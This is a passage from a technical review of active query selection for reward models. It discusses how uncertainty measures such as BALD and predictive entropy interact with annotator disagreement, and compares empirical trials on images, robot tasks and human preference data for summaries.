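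This is evidence against the simplest version of the suspected mistake. Predictive entropy selects pairs with small predicted gaps, and for these models, those would tend to be pairs that annotators agree are ties rather than pairs they disagree about. This fits the simulated robot experiments, where uncertainty-based rules also picked more ties.

A likely explanation is that a network predicts 50% for a new contested pair only if it has learned that similar pairs split evenly. If annotators lean towards longer answers overall, the network may predict with high confidence that people will prefer the longer answer, even in a pair that divides them. The system then treats the contested pair as settled and doesn't select it for labelling, which is the reverse of the suspected error. However, these results come from single networks trained on whole datasets, so they don't show what an ensemble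 would select after a few hundred labels.

Models that predict a range of scores for each answer detected split pairs somewhat better, scoring up to 0.62 on MultiPref and 0.65 on HelpSteer2. Replacing annotators with language models would hide the splits. On MultiPref, a language model judge named a winner in 74% of split pairs and 73% of pairs where annotators agreed. In *TaP*, language models agreed with one another on more than 90% of pairs, well above the rate for people.

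### Measuring reducible error directly

Paplhám and colleagues, who treat the spread of people's labels on a picture as the truth, call a model's excess error on that picture its regret. For a two-way label with true share p and predicted share q, the regret under log loss is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

The remaining loss is the entropy h(p), which is the true aleatoric uncertainty.

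Suppose people split evenly between "cat" and "dog" on one picture, and the model gives each label 50%. The regret is zero and the aleatoric uncertainty is 1 bit. On another picture, everybody says "cat" but the model gives it only 55%. The aleatoric uncertainty is zero and the regret is 0.86 bits. Predictive entropy is nearly the same for both pictures, at 1.00 and 0.99 bits.

Regret compares the model's prediction with the best possible one, even if the model's design can't produce it, so regret can include error that more labels won't remove. In the example with brief, medium and long answers, the best-fitting scores predicted that 42% of people would choose the brief answer over the medium one, but 60% did. That pair's regret stays at about 0.09 bits however many people answer. A rule that selected pairs by their true regret would keep selecting this pair, whereas exact BALD would stop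 once the posterior had narrowed.

Paplhám and colleagues compared fourteen methods of estimating uncertainty on CIFAR-10H, the set of 10,000 photographs with about fifty labels each. They ranked the methods by how well their epistemic estimates found the pictures with high regret, how accurate the networks became when those estimates chose the training labels, and how well the estimates spotted unfamiliar kinds of image. Here are four of the methods:

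| Method | Finding regret | Choosing labels | Spotting unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network, which predicts a distribution over label probabilities | 1st | 3rd | 5th |
| Variational Bayesian network, which approximates the posterior over its weights | 4th | 14th | 9th |
| DDU, which measures how far an image is from the training data | 5th | 13th | 2nd |
| Deep ensemble of five networks | 8th | 1st | 1st |

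The methods' rankings for finding regret and for choosing labels had a correlation of 0.18. The median correlation was −0.06 across a group of datasets that includes plankton and tree species, and the correlation was −0.08 for a set of faces labelled by apparent age. A method's success at spotting unfamiliar images, a common test of epistemic uncertainty, is therefore weak evidence that it will choose useful queries. Each method retrained its own network, so its rank in the label-choosing test also partly reflects how well that network learns.

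### Whether the estimates stay clear of human disagreement

The same experiments show that the labels "aleatoric" and "epistemic" fit the estimates poorly. For thirteen of the fourteen methods, the estimate of aleatoric uncertainty predicted regret on CIFAR-10H better than the epistemic estimate did, though often by a small margin. With the deep ensemble, for example, the aleatoric estimate scored 0.45 and the epistemic one 0.48, where 0 is a perfect order and 1 is a random one.

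This is less surprising if the two estimates measure nearly the same thing. In *Benchmarking Uncertainty Disentanglement*, Mucsányi, Kirchhof and Oh (2024) examined twelve methods that produce a range of plausible predictions. They split each method's predictive entropy into an epistemic part, BALD, and an aleatoric part, the average entropy that BALD subtracts from it. On ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, the rank correlation between the two parts was between 0.78 and 0.99 for every method. On the smaller CIFAR-10 collection, it was at least 0.93 for eleven of the twelve.

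If the two parts are correlated, BALD will also tend to be high on items that people disagree about. Mucsányi and colleagues see the correlations as a failure of the method used to split the uncertainty. They accept that some correlation is unavoidable, because ImageNet has fewer examples of the kinds of image that people find ambiguous, so models' reducible uncertainty about them is also higher. But they put this unavoidable correlation at no more than 0.45. They also found a pair of estimates from different methods with a correlation of only 0.15, which shows that separate signals are possible.

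Paplhám and colleagues object that the true quantities can be correlated too, so a high correlation between estimates may be accurate. Their evidence is the 0.87 correlation on CIFAR-10H reported earlier, but that figure depends on the training labels and the loss. The networks were trained on one label per image, so their training data didn't show where people disagreed. If people are evenly divided and a network predicts 95% for one label, the regret is 1.2 bits, so the reducible error is large where people disagree. Training on the full spread of labels lowered the correlation in all eight of the other image collections, and the median fell from about 0.55 to 0.36. With a loss that counted only wrong guesses as errors, the CIFAR-10H correlation was 0.22.

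So the objection is fair for models trained on one label per item, as most reward models are. Such a model may have a lot to learn about how much annotators disagree on a contested pair. A few extra labels can teach it this, provided the developer keeps each annotator's vote and the model can represent a split in the votes.

*Does Model Uncertainty Track Human Ambiguity?* (Singh and Pakrashi, 2026) compares model uncertainty with human disagreement item by item, using eight image classifiers trained on CIFAR-10 and on FER+, a set of faces that up to ten people labelled by expression. The rank correlation between a single classifier's uncertainty and human disagreement ranged from 0.24 to 0.55, and was higher on FER+. Averaging the eight classifiers' entropies gave a correlation of 0.36 on CIFAR-10 and 0.57 on FER+. BALD subtracts this kind of average, which is supposed to remove human disagreement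 from its score, but the average tracks that disagreement only moderately well.

For 50.4% of the photographs and 33.5% of the faces, all eight classifiers agreed on a label but people did not. The first figure makes the disagreement look larger than it was, because Singh and Pakrashi counted any departure from unanimity as a split, even one vote among fifty. Most of the split photographs had very little disagreement.

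Their counts also show that a vote-counting committee would favour images that divide people. People were divided on 64% of all the photographs, but on 85% of those where the classifiers disagreed. For the faces, the figures were 72% and 88%. The reward models' small predicted gaps, by contrast, didn't point to split pairs. Ambiguity in a photograph is often visible, as when a blurry animal could be a deer or a horse. But a model can recognise a long answer and a short one perfectly well without knowing that people disagree about which is better.

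In *Uncertainty Decomposition via Cyclical SG-MCMC and Soft-label Learning for Subjective NLP*, Inoshita and Ueno averaged the estimated aleatoric uncertainty for each of 23 emotions in the GoEmotions text dataset and compared it with how often annotators disagreed about that emotion. The correlation was 0.49 when the model trained on the spread of labels and 0.56 when it trained on majority labels. Simpler methods, including an ensemble, reached at most 0.36. On separate test data, the two correlations fell to 0.34 and 0.42. The estimates are imprecise because there are so few emotions, and the 95% interval for the 0.49 correlation runs from 0.10 to 0.78. A correlation across emotions is also weak evidence of which individual comments annotators disagree about.

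### When true disagreement chooses the labels

Selecting contested items on purpose is the most direct way to test the harm from querying them. Paplhám and colleagues did this by using true aleatoric uncertainty to choose which images to label, alongside the trial with true regret described earlier. The networks started with 500 labelled images and received 500 more in each of eight rounds. The table gives accuracy averaged over the rounds for the four collections on which they also ran nine ordinary uncertainty scores, with one majority label per image.

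| Collection | Random | True regret | True aleatoric uncertainty | Best ordinary score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiceBone | 77.1% | 77.5% | 76.5% | 79.1% |
| Pig | 51.0% | 47.7% | 46.0% | 51.3% |
| Plankton | 87.2% | 85.6% | 80.0% | 88.7% |
| Turkey | 81.7% | 80.9% | 77.6% | 84.3% |

Selecting the images that people disagreed about most did worse than random selection on all seven collections tested, including these four. When networks were trained on the full distribution of labels, it did worse on six of the seven. On the faces labelled by age, it increased the error for all fourteen methods. The deep ensemble's average error, for example, was 6.32 years with random selection, 6.77 with the most disputed faces, and 6.09 with faces selected by the ensemble's own estimate of epistemic uncertainty.

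These results support the concern about contested items, and they probably understate the problem for preferences. Each query here returned the majority label or the full spread of votes, whereas a typical preference query returns one person's answer. When people are evenly split on a pair, that answer is equally likely to favor either option.

These results don't show that ordinary uncertainty scores have this problem. The last column favours those scores a little because it reports whichever of the nine did best. But all nine beat true regret on all four collections and random selection on three. One of the nine is predictive entropy, which evidently selects for something more useful than human disagreement.

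In a separate test on CIFAR-10, Paplhám and colleagues compared choosing labels by the epistemic part of an estimate with choosing them by the aleatoric part. The aleatoric part led to higher accuracy for nine of the thirteen methods tested, though most of the differences were small. Subtracting the aleatoric part is sound in theory, but with current estimates it often doesn't help.

BALD's collapse on GoEmotions, described earlier, is the worst failure in this group of studies, but annotator disagreement may have little to do with it. Inoshita and Ueno link it to class imbalance, since BALD filled its batches of 500 comments with rare emotions. Annotators may also disagree most about rare emotions, and the experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

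That kind of imbalance can't arise in the same way with comparisons, because swapping the two options turns every "A" into a "B". But a pool of comparisons can still contain rare types of pair, such as two refusals, and a batch full of those would be just as unrepresentative.

### Few labels and few preferences

Most preference datasets have too few labels per pair to show which pairs are contested. With four labels, a pair on which annotators are evenly split gets a unanimous vote one time in eight, while a pair on which they split 90–10 gets a mixed vote about a third of the time. With three labels, the figures are one in four and 27%. These errors push any detector of split pairs towards a score of 0.5, so they may explain part of the reward models' poor results on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, but they can't explain why most of the scores were below 0.5.

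*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) needed at least two independent judgments per comparison, but reports that in many public datasets, diverse annotators each rate different answers. Of the four datasets it used, one uses reward models instead of human annotators, and another has several judgments for only a small subset of its comparisons.

The datasets with dozens of labels per item contain images to classify, so experiments on them don't test whether disagreement about one feature distorts a reward model's estimate of another, which is a central part of the problem. As shown earlier, annotators' disagreement about length can distort the estimated value of politeness. An image classifier, however, can learn to predict 50% for one ambiguous photograph without changing its predictions for clear ones.

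## Trials of active querying on recorded human preferences

Most trials of selection rules on human preferences start from a finished dataset. People have already compared every pair, the researchers hide the answers, and each query reveals one of them. This makes it easy to compare several rules on the same labels. But a pair leaves the pool once it has been queried, so a rule that favours contested pairs can't return to the same one and can only use its remaining queries on similar pairs.

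### Mixed results with robots and games

The ensemble method of Christiano and colleagues helped in about three quarters of the simulated-robot and Atari game tasks, according to Gleave and Irving (2022) in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. Christiano and colleagues thought it would be better to choose queries by the expected value of information, meaning how much the answer is likely to improve the system's later behavior, but left that to later work. *Active Reward Modelling for Agent Alignment*, a dissertation on the mixed results, concludes that whether active selection beats random selection depends heavily on the environment and the task.

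In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) worked with recorded robot movements and got better results from ensemble disagreement than from information gain or any other method they tried. They scored each pair of clips as p(1 − p), where p is the share of networks that favours the first clip. This score can overrate pairs on which annotators disagree, but they assume that a single expert answers every query, so their data should contain no such pairs.

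They also found that a robot's performance can be a poor guide to what a system has learned about preferences. On many standard tasks, a robot trained with every reward replaced by zero or a constant performed about as well as one trained on the true rewards. A robot could therefore do well on these tasks even if the queries had taught the system nothing.

### Four rules and 4,096 labels

Gleave and Irving tried active selection on a language model. They used existing human comparisons of machine-written summaries of Reddit posts, with 92,858 pairs for training. Their main reward model had 417 million parameters and was a copy of a small pretrained language model with a new final layer.

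The ensemble consisted of copies of one network, each with a different random final layer. Every comparison was randomly given a weight of either two or zero, separately for each copy, so each copy learned from a different half of the data.

At each step the system drew 16 unlabelled pairs at random, and a selection rule picked one of them to reveal, up to a total of 4,096 labels. Gleave and Irving compared four rules:

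- random selection
- uncertainty sampling, which is predictive entropy under another name
- variance among the networks' predicted probabilities
- Thompson sampling, which picks one network at random and takes the pair to which that network gives the highest reward

Over five runs, no rule was significantly more accurate than random selection. This held for new Reddit comparisons and for summaries of news articles, and with a budget of 1,024 labels.

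Rules for choosing queries had little room to improve accuracy. Even with all the training comparisons, the 417-million-parameter model matched people's choices on only 61.8% (±3 points) of the Reddit test pairs, about 12 points above the 50% expected from guessing. Noise in the answers doesn't fully explain this low accuracy, since an earlier model with 6.7 billion parameters reached 70.8% on one subset of the comparisons.

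### Did noisy answers drown out the signal?

Gleave and Irving conjecture that uncertainty sampling failed because people's answers are much noisier on some pairs than on others. They think aleatoric uncertainty on the summaries was large and uneven enough to mask the epistemic uncertainty.

This is the suspected mistake in a broader form, because aleatoric uncertainty includes slips and indecision as well as differences in preference. Gleave and Irving did not separate these sources. The reward models Zhang and colleagues studied predicted smaller reward gaps for pairs that annotators called ties than for pairs they disagreed on. If the summary model behaved the same way, uncertainty sampling would have picked mostly near-ties.

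The variance rule didn't beat random selection either, which also makes it harder to blame noise alone. This rule ignores randomness that all the networks predict equally, so it should have done better if aleatoric uncertainty were the only obstacle. Thompson sampling's failure is less informative, because that rule favors summaries with high scores rather than targeting epistemic uncertainty.

### Testing the estimates against an oracle

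Gleave and Irving needed the true probability of each answer to check the ensemble's uncertainty estimates. They trained an oracle on all the human comparisons, treated its predictions as the true probabilities, and sampled new labels from them. They then trained an ensemble on part of this artificial data. For each pair, they could calculate how far the ensemble's prediction was from the oracle's. This difference is essentially the regret that Paplhám and colleagues measured on photographs.

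The variance among the networks was a weak guide to this error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three networks and peaked at 0.36 with 42, a correlation that explains about 13% of the variation. Gleave and Irving suspect the networks were too similar. All of them started from the same pretrained model, and fine-tuning works well because it keeps networks close to that model. Networks that make the same mistake agree, so their variance is low where they are wrong. Extrapolating from their results, Gleave and Irving thought thousands of networks might be enough.

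The oracle gives every label from one set of predictions, so its data contain near-ties and random answers but no groups of annotators with opposing preferences. The estimates were still poor, so the variance rule's failure can be explained without disagreement between people, although such disagreement may have made the estimates worse in the trial on human labels.

Poor estimates may not be the whole explanation either. Paplhám and colleagues selected images by their true regret and still generally did no better than random selection. If the same is true of summaries, even a perfect estimate of the error would not have helped. To find out how much any selection rule could gain, Gleave and Irving suggest greedily choosing the comparisons that most improve accuracy on held-out data, but they leave this to later work.

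### Repeated prompts and a diversity term

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) study the same summaries in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models* but reach a different diagnosis. They blame redundant batches, the problem BatchBALD was designed to fix, but consider BatchBALD too computationally demanding at this scale.

Their system chose 320 pairs at a time over 75 rounds, or 24,000 in total. The pool contained only about 14,000 distinct posts, each appearing in six or seven pairs on average. In a batch chosen by BALD, only about 70% of the posts were distinct. On the Reddit test set, BALD was no better than random selection, as in the earlier trial.

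The researchers' method, BAL-PM, adds a term that favours posts unlike those already selected. A language model turns each post into a vector, and the method finds the distance to its 13th nearest neighbour in the whole dataset. It then counts how many posts within that distance the system has already selected. With the paper's settings, the score of a pair is

BALD + 0.01 × (log D − ψ(n + 1))

Here D is twice the distance to the 13th neighbour, n is the number of selected neighbours, and ψ is the digamma function, which behaves much like a logarithm. The first selected neighbour lowers the expression in brackets by 1, the second by 1/2, the third by 1/3, and so on. The method updates n after every choice within a batch, so it can move to another part of the dataset before new labels arrive.

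BAL-PM needed 33% fewer labels than random selection on the Reddit comparisons and 68% fewer on the news articles, which were not in its training data. With 24,000 Reddit labels, it matched a model trained on all 92,858. With much larger language models, it needed 31% to 33% fewer labels on Reddit, and BALD alone still did not help. Adding the diversity term to other uncertainty scores also improved them, which supports the view that redundant queries were the problem.

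### Whether diversity keeps a system away from contested pairs

A diversity term could also limit repeated queries on contested pairs. If posts about a divisive subject have similar vectors, selecting one makes the others less likely to be chosen, even if BALD wrongly keeps giving them high scores.

With the paper's settings, however, this effect is small. The deduction is 0.01 for the first selected neighbour and reaches about 0.03 when all 13 have been selected. If BALD is in nats, an unanswered pair for which every rate is equally plausible scores 0.19. The ten-network ensemble described earlier scored a contested pair at 0.64 after its members had memorised opposite labels for it. The diversity term can break up a cluster of pairs with similar scores, but it is too weak to correct an error of that size.

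The diversity term also considers only the posts, not the summaries. Annotators can disagree about whether a short or long summary is better, whatever the post is about. A system could ask them to compare a short summary with a long one for hundreds of unrelated posts, and the term would not discourage it. BAL-PM therefore limits repeated queries about the same subject, but not about the same disputed feature of the summaries. The diversity term's influence also declines as the system works through the distinct posts, so BALD has more weight in later rounds.

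Melo and colleagues counted distinct posts but not pairs on which people disagree. They came closest to testing whether annotator disagreement is mistaken for reducible uncertainty when they replaced BALD with predictive entropy and kept the diversity term. This version did much worse, which they attribute to noisy labels, citing typical annotator agreement of 60% to 75% on such data.

This comparison is the best evidence from human labels that a rule that favors pairs with noisy answers wastes queries, but it isn't conclusive. Predictive entropy can be as high as 0.69 nats and usually varies more between pairs than BALD does. If the diversity weight stayed at 0.01, it would have had less influence on the entropy version, so some of the redundancy may have returned. The noise also includes slips and near-ties, which the comparison does not separate from contested pairs.

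The performance measure affects how wasteful it looks to label a contested pair. Gleave and Irving counted how often the model's predicted choice matched the human choice, while Melo and colleagues used the log of the probability that the model gave to the human choice. Suppose people split evenly on a pair, and more labels lower the model's predicted probability for one option from 80% to 50%. Accuracy on the pair stays at 50%, so the first measure shows no benefit from the extra labels, but expected log loss falls from 0.92 to 0.69 nats.

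*Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) tested uncertainty sampling on Anthropic's human-labeled comparisons of chatbot answers, in batches of 50 and averaged over 50 runs. Uncertainty sampling lagged at first but eventually came close to the paper's own method, while a rule designed to cover the features of the answers started well and then stalled. If uncertainty sampling had kept choosing contested pairs, its lag would probably have grown as the other pairs became predictable. However, each pair had one fixed label, so the experiment can't show which pairs were contested.

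### Labels from a crowd

In *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, Zhou and Bıyık come closest to changing only the source of the labels. They used 12 simulated tasks involving walking robots, a robotic hand and mazes. The learner started with eight labelled pairs, then used information gain to choose 60 more from a pool of 150,000. They compared five ways of representing uncertainty about the reward model, each with both active and random selection.

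The main experiments used labels from a simulated annotator that mislabeled about 5% to 15% of pairs. The table shows how much active selection improved a measure of how quickly each method learned to predict the labels.

| Way of representing uncertainty | Gain over random selection | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of five networks | +0.12 | Yes |
| Laplace approximation | +0.04 | Yes |
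| Sampling the weights of the last layer | +0.03 | Yes |
| The paper's own method, a Kalman filter | +0.01 | No |
| Dropout, which switches off random parts of a network | −0.02 | No |

With crowd-sourced human labels, active selection did not beat random selection for any of the five methods. Zhou and Bıyık averaged their curves over all 12 tasks and five runs, so it is unclear whether active selection helped on particular tasks. None of the methods predicted the crowd's answers very well. This fits the researchers' suspicion that the crowd had mixed preferences, which their method wasn't designed to learn.

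The contrast is clearest for the ensemble, which active selection helped a lot when one simulated annotator gave the labels and not at all when a crowd did. Disagreement within the crowd could explain this. But people in the crowd may also have made more mistakes than the simulated annotator, or judged the clips by qualities that the reward model could not represent, and either could have removed the advantage.

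The Kalman filter results are less relevant to the suspected mistake than they may seem, because active selection hadn't clearly helped the filter with simulated labels either. The selection rule also mattered. When Zhou and Bıyık replaced information gain with predictive entropy or vote counting, active selection no longer helped either of the two methods that predicted preferences best, even though one reward function had produced all the labels.

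Zhou and Bıyık note that their filter keeps a belief with a single peak, and suggest methods that allow several. That might not be enough, because a belief with two peaks represents uncertainty about which of two utility functions everybody shares. As more labels arrive, the belief will usually settle on one function or a compromise, or swing between the two as in the earlier two-hypothesis example. To describe a divided population, the model has to allow both functions to be in use at once. The ensemble's failure is consistent with this, since its five networks can represent different peaks but each assigns one utility function to everyone.

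### When one judge gives all the labels

Some recent trials on language models use another model in place of human annotators. The resulting labels can't reflect differences between people, so these trials are a useful control. If uncertainty-based rules also fail in these trials, their failures on human data may not come from pairs that annotators disagree about.

Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, took their labels from existing reward models, which scored answers to prompts about helpfulness and harmlessness. They compared eight selection rules with three language models. The two best used D-optimality, a criterion from classical statistics that scores a batch by the determinant of

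Σ p(1 − p) d dᵀ

where d is the difference between the feature vectors of the two answers in a pair, and the sum runs over all pairs in the batch. The determinant is large only if the pairs differ in many directions, so ten near-copies of one pair add little. Predictive entropy and BatchBALD did worse, and their results varied more between runs.

All the scores came from one source, so disagreement between people can't explain why predictive entropy did badly. Predictive entropy scores each pair separately and sums the scores, so unlike D-optimality it has no way to avoid choosing near-duplicates. If people gave the labels, D-optimality might not avoid contested pairs, because its factor p(1 − p) is largest when the model predicts an even split.

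Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 language models answer each prompt and used different rules to choose two of the answers for comparison. A judge model scored both answers for truthfulness, honesty, helpfulness and following instructions, and the higher average won. The researchers used the resulting comparisons in two ways: to train a reward model, and to fine-tune a language model directly without one. Here are the improvements over the starting model for six of the rules:

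| How the rule picks two answers | Fine-tuned model, average of four benchmarks | Reward model benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| At random | +0.046 | +0.278 |
| Most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | +0.016 | +0.297 |
| Likely best answers (double Thompson sampling) | +0.023 | +0.224 |
| Likely best answer and its closest rival (MaxMinLCB) | +0.016 | +0.230 |
| Likely best and worst answers (DRTS) | +0.127 | +0.312 |
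| Largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | +0.120 | +0.339 |

Melikidze and colleagues treat differences of at least 0.008 on the first measure and 0.02 on the second as significant. InfoMax, the rule that most directly targets epistemic uncertainty, was therefore clearly worse than random selection for fine-tuning and about level with it for the reward model. The two rules that look for the best answers were worse on both measures. The researchers explain that these rules find two good answers, and the difference between them is too small to learn much from.

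The best rules pick pairs with a large predicted gap, the opposite of uncertainty sampling. These rules could still select contested pairs, because Zhang and colleagues found that reward models often predict a clear winner on pairs that divide people.

### Comparing the explanations

The trials suggest at least four reasons why uncertainty-based selection can fail to beat random selection. For each reason, the table gives the main evidence for it and the evidence that it can't explain all of the results.

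| Explanation | Evidence for it | Why it can't be the full explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People disagree or answer noisily | Predictive entropy did much worse than BALD in BAL-PM, and the ensemble lost its advantage on crowd labels | Uncertainty-based rules also lost to random selection when one judge gave every label |
| The uncertainty estimates are poor | Ensemble variance had a correlation of at most 0.36 with the true error | Ensemble estimates helped on the same summaries when combined with diversity |
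| The chosen pairs are redundant | Only about 70% of posts in a BALD batch were distinct, and adding diversity helped | Gleave and Irving drew 16 new random pairs for every choice, which should have limited repetition |
| All pairs are about equally informative | No rule beat random selection on the summaries in the first trial | BAL-PM saved a third of the labels on the same summaries |

The comparison between the two summary trials is the most informative because both used the same human labels. BAL-PM needed fewer labels, which shows that some sets of pairs are more useful than others. Melo and colleagues got worse results when they removed the uncertainty score and selected for diversity alone, so the ensemble's estimates must have contained useful information.

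This weakens the idea that networks based on one pretrained model are too similar to be useful. The networks in BAL-PM were small add-ons to a single language model whose weights stayed fixed, so they had even more in common than the fully fine-tuned networks in the first trial. But the two trials also differed in model size, number of labels and measure of success, and any of these could explain part of the difference in their results.

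The fourth explanation may still hold for other datasets. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026) raises the question of how much selection can add when the candidate answers come from a strong pretrained model and are therefore already varied and relevant. In *LEMUR*, whose labels come from simulated teachers, choosing the most uncertain clips from a pool ten times as large as needed gave only a modest gain over random selection. How much behaviour each clip covered mattered much more.

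The results from *ActiveUltraFeedback* suggest a fifth reason. A rule can choose comparisons that reduce uncertainty about the scores but are poor examples for fine-tuning, which is what developers want the labels for.

Active querying can therefore fail to beat random selection for reasons other than human disagreement. In the first summary trial, weak uncertainty estimates and a low accuracy ceiling seem more likely causes. In the second, redundancy is the best-supported explanation for BALD's failure, because results improved when the researchers removed it. Disagreement is a more plausible cause in the crowd-labelled robot tasks, but nobody has separated it from ordinary mistakes there.

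### The share of contested pairs among the queries

These trials report how well the model predicts preferences after a given number of labels. None of the trials on human labels reports what share of the chosen pairs is contested, or how that compares with the share in the pool. In MultiPref, for example, annotators diverged on 39% of pairs. If a rule neither seeks nor avoids such pairs, they would make up about 39% of its queries. The share would be clearly higher for a rule that mistakes disagreement for reducible uncertainty.

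Learning curves can't replace this count, because a rule can gain from finding informative pairs and lose as much by choosing contested ones. Suppose 40% of a pool is contested and the model learns nothing from labels on contested pairs. Of every 100 random queries, 60 are useful. Another rule sends 70 of every 100 queries to contested pairs, but the model learns twice as much from each of the other 30 as from a random uncontested pair. The rule's learning curve is therefore the same as that of random selection. A researcher who saw only the curve would wrongly conclude that the rule can't recognise informative pairs, when its queries to contested pairs had cancelled the gain from finding them.

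## Methods that represent the disagreement, and how they have been tested

Counting the contested pairs among a rule's queries would reveal the mistake but not prevent it. To prevent it, a system needs a model that can represent disagreement and a selection rule that uses that information. The available methods differ mainly in the data they need about the annotators. Some need only the answers, while others also need a record of which answers came from the same person.

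### What the usual procedure takes for granted

Gruber, Alber and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Active Learning under (Human) Label Variation*, list three assumptions behind the usual active-learning loop: every item has one correct label, the labeler gives it without error, and all items are equally difficult or costly to label. They argue that if people can reasonably disagree, every step of the loop has to change.

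For training, they call for loss functions that compare the predicted distribution of labels with the observed one. With comparisons, developers mainly have to stop training on the majority label, which pushes the prediction towards 100%. If 60 of 100 people choose option A, a model trained on the 100 votes as separate examples has its lowest log loss when it predicts 60%, and a loss based on the whole distribution is also lowest at that prediction.

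Gruber and colleagues object to selecting queries by predictive entropy for the same reason as Houlsby and colleagues. They add that standard selection rules ignore the option of labelling an item more than once.

The loop also needs a rule for choosing annotators, because it matters who supplies a label. Developers must also separate real differences from errors. Gruber and colleagues found that most existing work avoids this problem by treating all variation as noise or all of it as genuine. They propose a conceptual framework but did not test it.

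### A range of utilities for each option

Distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues proposed alongside their Borda count theorem, needs only anonymous answers. It gives each option a distribution of utilities instead of a single score. In the simpler version the distribution is normal, so the network outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each option. When an annotator prefers a to b, the loss is

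−log Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

Here Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. The loss is therefore the negative log of the probability that a utility drawn from a's distribution exceeds one drawn from b's. A categorical version spreads probability over evenly spaced utility values and counts ties as half a win.

Suppose a's mean is 2 points higher than b's. If both standard deviations are 0.5, the model predicts that 99.8% of people will choose a. If b's standard deviation is 3 instead, it predicts 74%.

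This flexibility lets the model fit the earlier example that no Bradley-Terry scores could, in which 60% of people preferred the brief answer to each of the others and everybody preferred the medium answer to the long one. If the medium answer has a mean of 0 and the long one a mean of −1, both with a standard deviation of 0.2, and the brief answer has a mean of 25 and a standard deviation of 100, the model predicts 60%, 60% and almost 100% for these preferences. The brief answer, which experts rank first and beginners rank last, has the widest distribution. Comparisons alone aren't enough to determine its average utility, and the mean of 25 is not that average.

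Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on the simulated population described earlier, in which hidden context affects only options at 0.8 and above. The distributional models correctly gave wide distributions to those options.

To summarise how much hidden context matters in a whole dataset, they use a version of the r² statistic from regression:

r² = variance of the means / (variance of the means + average variance within options)

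An r² of 1 means the options' observed features explain all the variation in utility. In the simulated population, the true utilities have an r² of 0.34, even though hidden context affects only a fifth of the options.

They then trained models on the dataset that combines helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, without recording which instruction the annotators had followed.

| Training data | r², normal distributions | r², categorical distributions |
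|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness comparisons only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness comparisons only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

Both versions detected the mixture, but they give very different r² values for the same helpfulness data, so r² is useful for comparing datasets with one version of the method, not as an absolute measure of disagreement. It also counts annotators' slips and indecision as hidden context. A mixture of two labelling instructions that often conflict is probably easier to detect than differences in taste. Zhang and colleagues found that when a pair divided annotators, models that predict a range of scores detected the split only somewhat better than guessing.

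The spread can also make a system more cautious. Siththaranjan and colleagues collected jailbreaks, prompts designed to make a chatbot give a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary model trained on both kinds of data did so 25.1% of the time. The categorical model did so 32.1% of the time, but only 13.4% when it scored each answer by the 1st percentile of its distribution. Its accuracy on helpfulness stayed at 66.2%. The benefit therefore came from penalising answers with disputed utilities, not from better average scores.

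A selection rule that uses this method could avoid a pair as too noisy even though people agree about it, because the loss draws the two utilities independently, as if different people had judged the two options. Suppose one of two brief answers contains an error that everybody notices. In the example above, each brief answer would have a standard deviation of 100, so with a 1-point difference in their means, the model would predict that the correct answer is preferred 50.3% of the time, although everyone prefers it. To predict 99%, the means would have to differ by about 330 points, which would make the predictions for comparisons with medium and long answers wrong.

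### Adding uncertainty from limited data

Siththaranjan and colleagues stress that their distributions represent hidden context, not uncertainty from limited data, so the distributions can stay wide even with unlimited answers. A rule that selected the options with the widest distributions would mistake disagreement for reducible uncertainty and send more queries to options people are already known to disagree about.

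The missing part could come from an ensemble. Train several distributional models on different resamples of the answers, and let model k predict

pₖ = Φ((μₖ(a) − μₖ(b)) / √(σₖ(a)² + σₖ(b)²))

The BALD score is then h(average of pₖ) − average of h(pₖ). Suppose four models predict 45%, 48%, 52% and 55% for a well-studied contested pair. The average is 50%, but BALD is only 0.004 bits because each model predicts a near-even split. If the models instead predict 10%, 30%, 70% and 90% for a new pair, the average is again 50%, but BALD is 0.32 bits.

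This would help only if the models learned the spread. Networks that memorise individual labels could still confidently make opposite predictions for a contested pair, as in the earlier ensemble example. Siththaranjan and colleagues worked with fixed datasets and did not use their method to choose queries.

### Information about everyone and about one person

If the system records which answers come from the same person, it can separate two kinds of unknown. Let θ be the parameters that apply to everyone, such as what experts and beginners each prefer. Let z be what is particular to the person answering, such as which of the two groups they belong to. By the chain rule of information theory, the expected information in an answer y has two parts:

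I(y; θ, z) = I(y; θ) + I(y; z | θ)

The left side is BALD applied to all the unknowns. On the right, I(y; θ) is the information the answer is expected to give about the shared parameters, and I(y; z | θ) is the information it would give about the person if the shared parameters were known.

The nuisance-parameter formula of Houlsby and colleagues gives the shared part:

I(y; θ) = H[y] − E[H[y | θ]]

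Here z is the nuisance parameter, so the system averages its predictions over z before computing H[y | θ]. The personal part is what remains:

I(y; z | θ) = E[H[y | θ]] − E[H[y | θ, z]]

Suppose there are two camps of equal size, and everyone chooses the option they prefer 90% of the time. The table gives both parts, in bits, for four queries.

| Query | Total | Shared part | Personal part |
|---|---|---|---|
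| Everyone has the same preference, but the system doesn't know which; new annotator | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |
| The camps disagree, and the system knows what each prefers; new annotator | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The camps disagree, but the system doesn't know which camp prefers which option; new annotator | 0.53 | 0 | 0.53 |
| The same pair; annotator whose camp the system knows | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0 |

Ordinary BALD gives all four queries the same score, although their answers provide different information. When each camp's preferences are already known, asking a new annotator about a contested pair is a good way to find out which camp they belong to, but it adds no information about what the camps prefer.

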